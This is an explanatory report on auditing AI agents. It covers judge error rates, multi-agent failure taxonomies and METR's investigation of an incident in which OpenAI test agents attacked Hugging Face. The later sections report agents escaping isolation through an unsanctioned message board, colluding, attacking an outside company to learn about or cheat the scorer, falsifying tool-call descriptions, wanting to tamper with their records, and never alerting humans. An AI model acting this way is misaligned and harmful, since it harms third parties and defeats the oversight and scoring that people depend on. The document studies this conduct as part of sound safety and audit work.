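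*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that needs no human labels. The judge compares a correct run with a copy damaged in a known way and picks the better one. This can show whether the judge prefers longer runs, overlooks a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or misses a wrong value sent to a real tool. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

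### Longer runs

There is little direct evidence on how agreement between judges and people changes with the length of a run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains why long runs should be harder to judge. A run can have hundreds of steps, and for each one its judge has to decide which of many subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was still feasible and whether the step made progress.

The earlier results also suggest that length matters, since FALAT was much worse at finding the decisive step in the longer hand-crafted runs than in the short generated ones. But the two groups differed in other ways, and a judge might still recognise that a long run had failed even if it couldn't find the decisive step.

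Small error rates add up when a judge checks every step. If a judge wrongly flags one correct step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it would flag about 4 per cent of clean 40-step runs and 18 per cent of clean 200-step runs. An auditor should therefore report agreement separately for short and long runs.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of faulty runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. The airline applies it to 10,000 runs, of which 1 per cent are faulty.

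| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs are faulty, or about 15 per cent. In general, if a share $p$ of runs are faulty, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If half of the runs were faulty, about 95 per cent of the flags would be correct.

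Agreement figures such as kappa also depend on how common faults are. With the same error rates, this judge would have a kappa of 0.85 on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and clean runs, but only 0.25 on the airline's runs. Success and failure were fairly evenly balanced in *iOSWorld* and the 931 phone runs, so high agreement on sets like these doesn't mean that most flags for a rare fault will be right.

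The judge is still useful because it reduces the time people spend on review. If a person needs 20 minutes per run, checking the 585 flagged runs takes 195 hours, while checking all 10,000 takes more than 3,300. A second judge with the same error rates could reduce the list to about 106 runs, 81 of them faulty, but the two judges would miss 19 faulty runs instead of 10. This estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful for similar models.

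An auditor who checks only the flagged runs can't tell how many faults the judge missed. Even if the auditor also reads 300 random unflagged runs and finds no faults, the fault rate among unflagged runs could still be 1 per cent, which would mean about 94 missed faults, more than the judge caught.

An auditor who only wants the overall fault rate can correct for the judge's errors:

$$\text{fault rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.0585-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.01$$

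But if the false-alarm rate were really 4 per cent, the same number of flags would imply a fault rate of 2.2 per cent. For rare faults, the auditor therefore needs a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### What several agents add

Now suppose the airline divides the work among three agents. The fares agent reads the rule and reports that the ticket is refundable, the planning agent relies on that report and decides on a refund, and the payments agent sends £540 as the planning agent instructed. The auditor has to find out what information each agent had and which of them, if any, was supposed to check the refund against the rule.

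Blaming only the fares agent would overlook the missing check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when each one works as designed. Auditing each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Agents may also communicate outside the main record, for instance through a shared file. The payments agent's record might show that it read "refundable" in the file but not who wrote it. To trace the claim, the auditor would need the file's history and the other agents' records.

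The order of events can be uncertain too. Suppose the planning agent posts "hold the refund" at 14:02:05 and the payments agent issues the refund at 14:02:09. If their clocks differ by ten seconds, the refund may have come first. Even if the clocks are accurate, the payments agent may not have read the message before issuing the refund, so it didn't necessarily ignore the instruction. The auditor therefore needs to know when each message was sent and when each agent read it.

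### A taxonomy of failures in teams

Cemri and colleagues built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to classify such problems. It has 14 failure modes, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives the size of its collection as 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three broad categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example from the airline |
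| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Agents break their task or role instructions, or don't know when to stop | The payments agent changes the refund plan, which is not its job |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input, drifts from the task or restarts the conversation | The fares agent sends a correction, and the payments agent ignores it |
| Task verification | Checks are missing or wrong | A checking agent confirms that £540 was paid but not that the customer was owed it |

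A language model labelled the records, so the counts depend on its error rates. If the model wrongly assigned each of the 14 labels to 5 per cent of the records where it didn't apply, and these errors were independent, about half of the records with no failures would get at least one false label.

A correct label may still not identify the cause of a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. Some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem.

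According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not eliminate all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. That is plausible for a missing check like the airline's. But a count of past failures can't show how many a better model would have avoided. Finding that out would require running the same team on the same tasks with the better model.

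### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators reconstructed what happened. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

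They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent records that included the agents' reasoning. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents.

At first the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing from the records. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the records covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had used the board.

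The investigators then drew another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and believed they had the right agent for six more. METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. A result of 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a share of about 95 per cent, but the set was clearly far more complete than before. From the fuller set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of a project as they had thought.

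### Reading the records

Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, and rated the relevant entries from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents summarised the results in well over 1,000 pages, while the investigators read selected passages and made spot checks. METR acknowledges that it had to rely heavily on these summaries.

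The investigators caught several mistakes, including one Sol agent leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and another reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves Sol. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

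The searches produced both false positives and misses, as in the base-rate example. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted a human. Another search found at least 96 records in which agents had falsified what a tool call appeared to do, but it missed some cases the investigators already knew about. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

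Results also varied with the wording of the criteria. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of agents showed interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

The records did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test also favoured parts of the records with many known times. An error of a minute could reverse the apparent order of events in some exchanges, such as one in which an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead.

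Responsibility was spread widely. One coordinating agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator, often through other agents. An auditor who read only the coordinator's record would have missed most of the delegation.

### Motive and open questions

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They had found a way to cheat but wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them.

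Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Sol tagged the motives in each agent's written reasoning, which could include several. It tagged 97 agents as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

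The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that they had no time to check the tags carefully. The agents also joined after the attack began, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. Written reasoning can leave out real influences, too. There is strong evidence that agents were interested in the scorer, but weaker evidence that this was their main motive.

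It is unclear whether the agents would have fooled the scorer. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

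OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the report marks. METR also says that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, which affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has, and said the law should require this after serious incidents if companies don't offer it.
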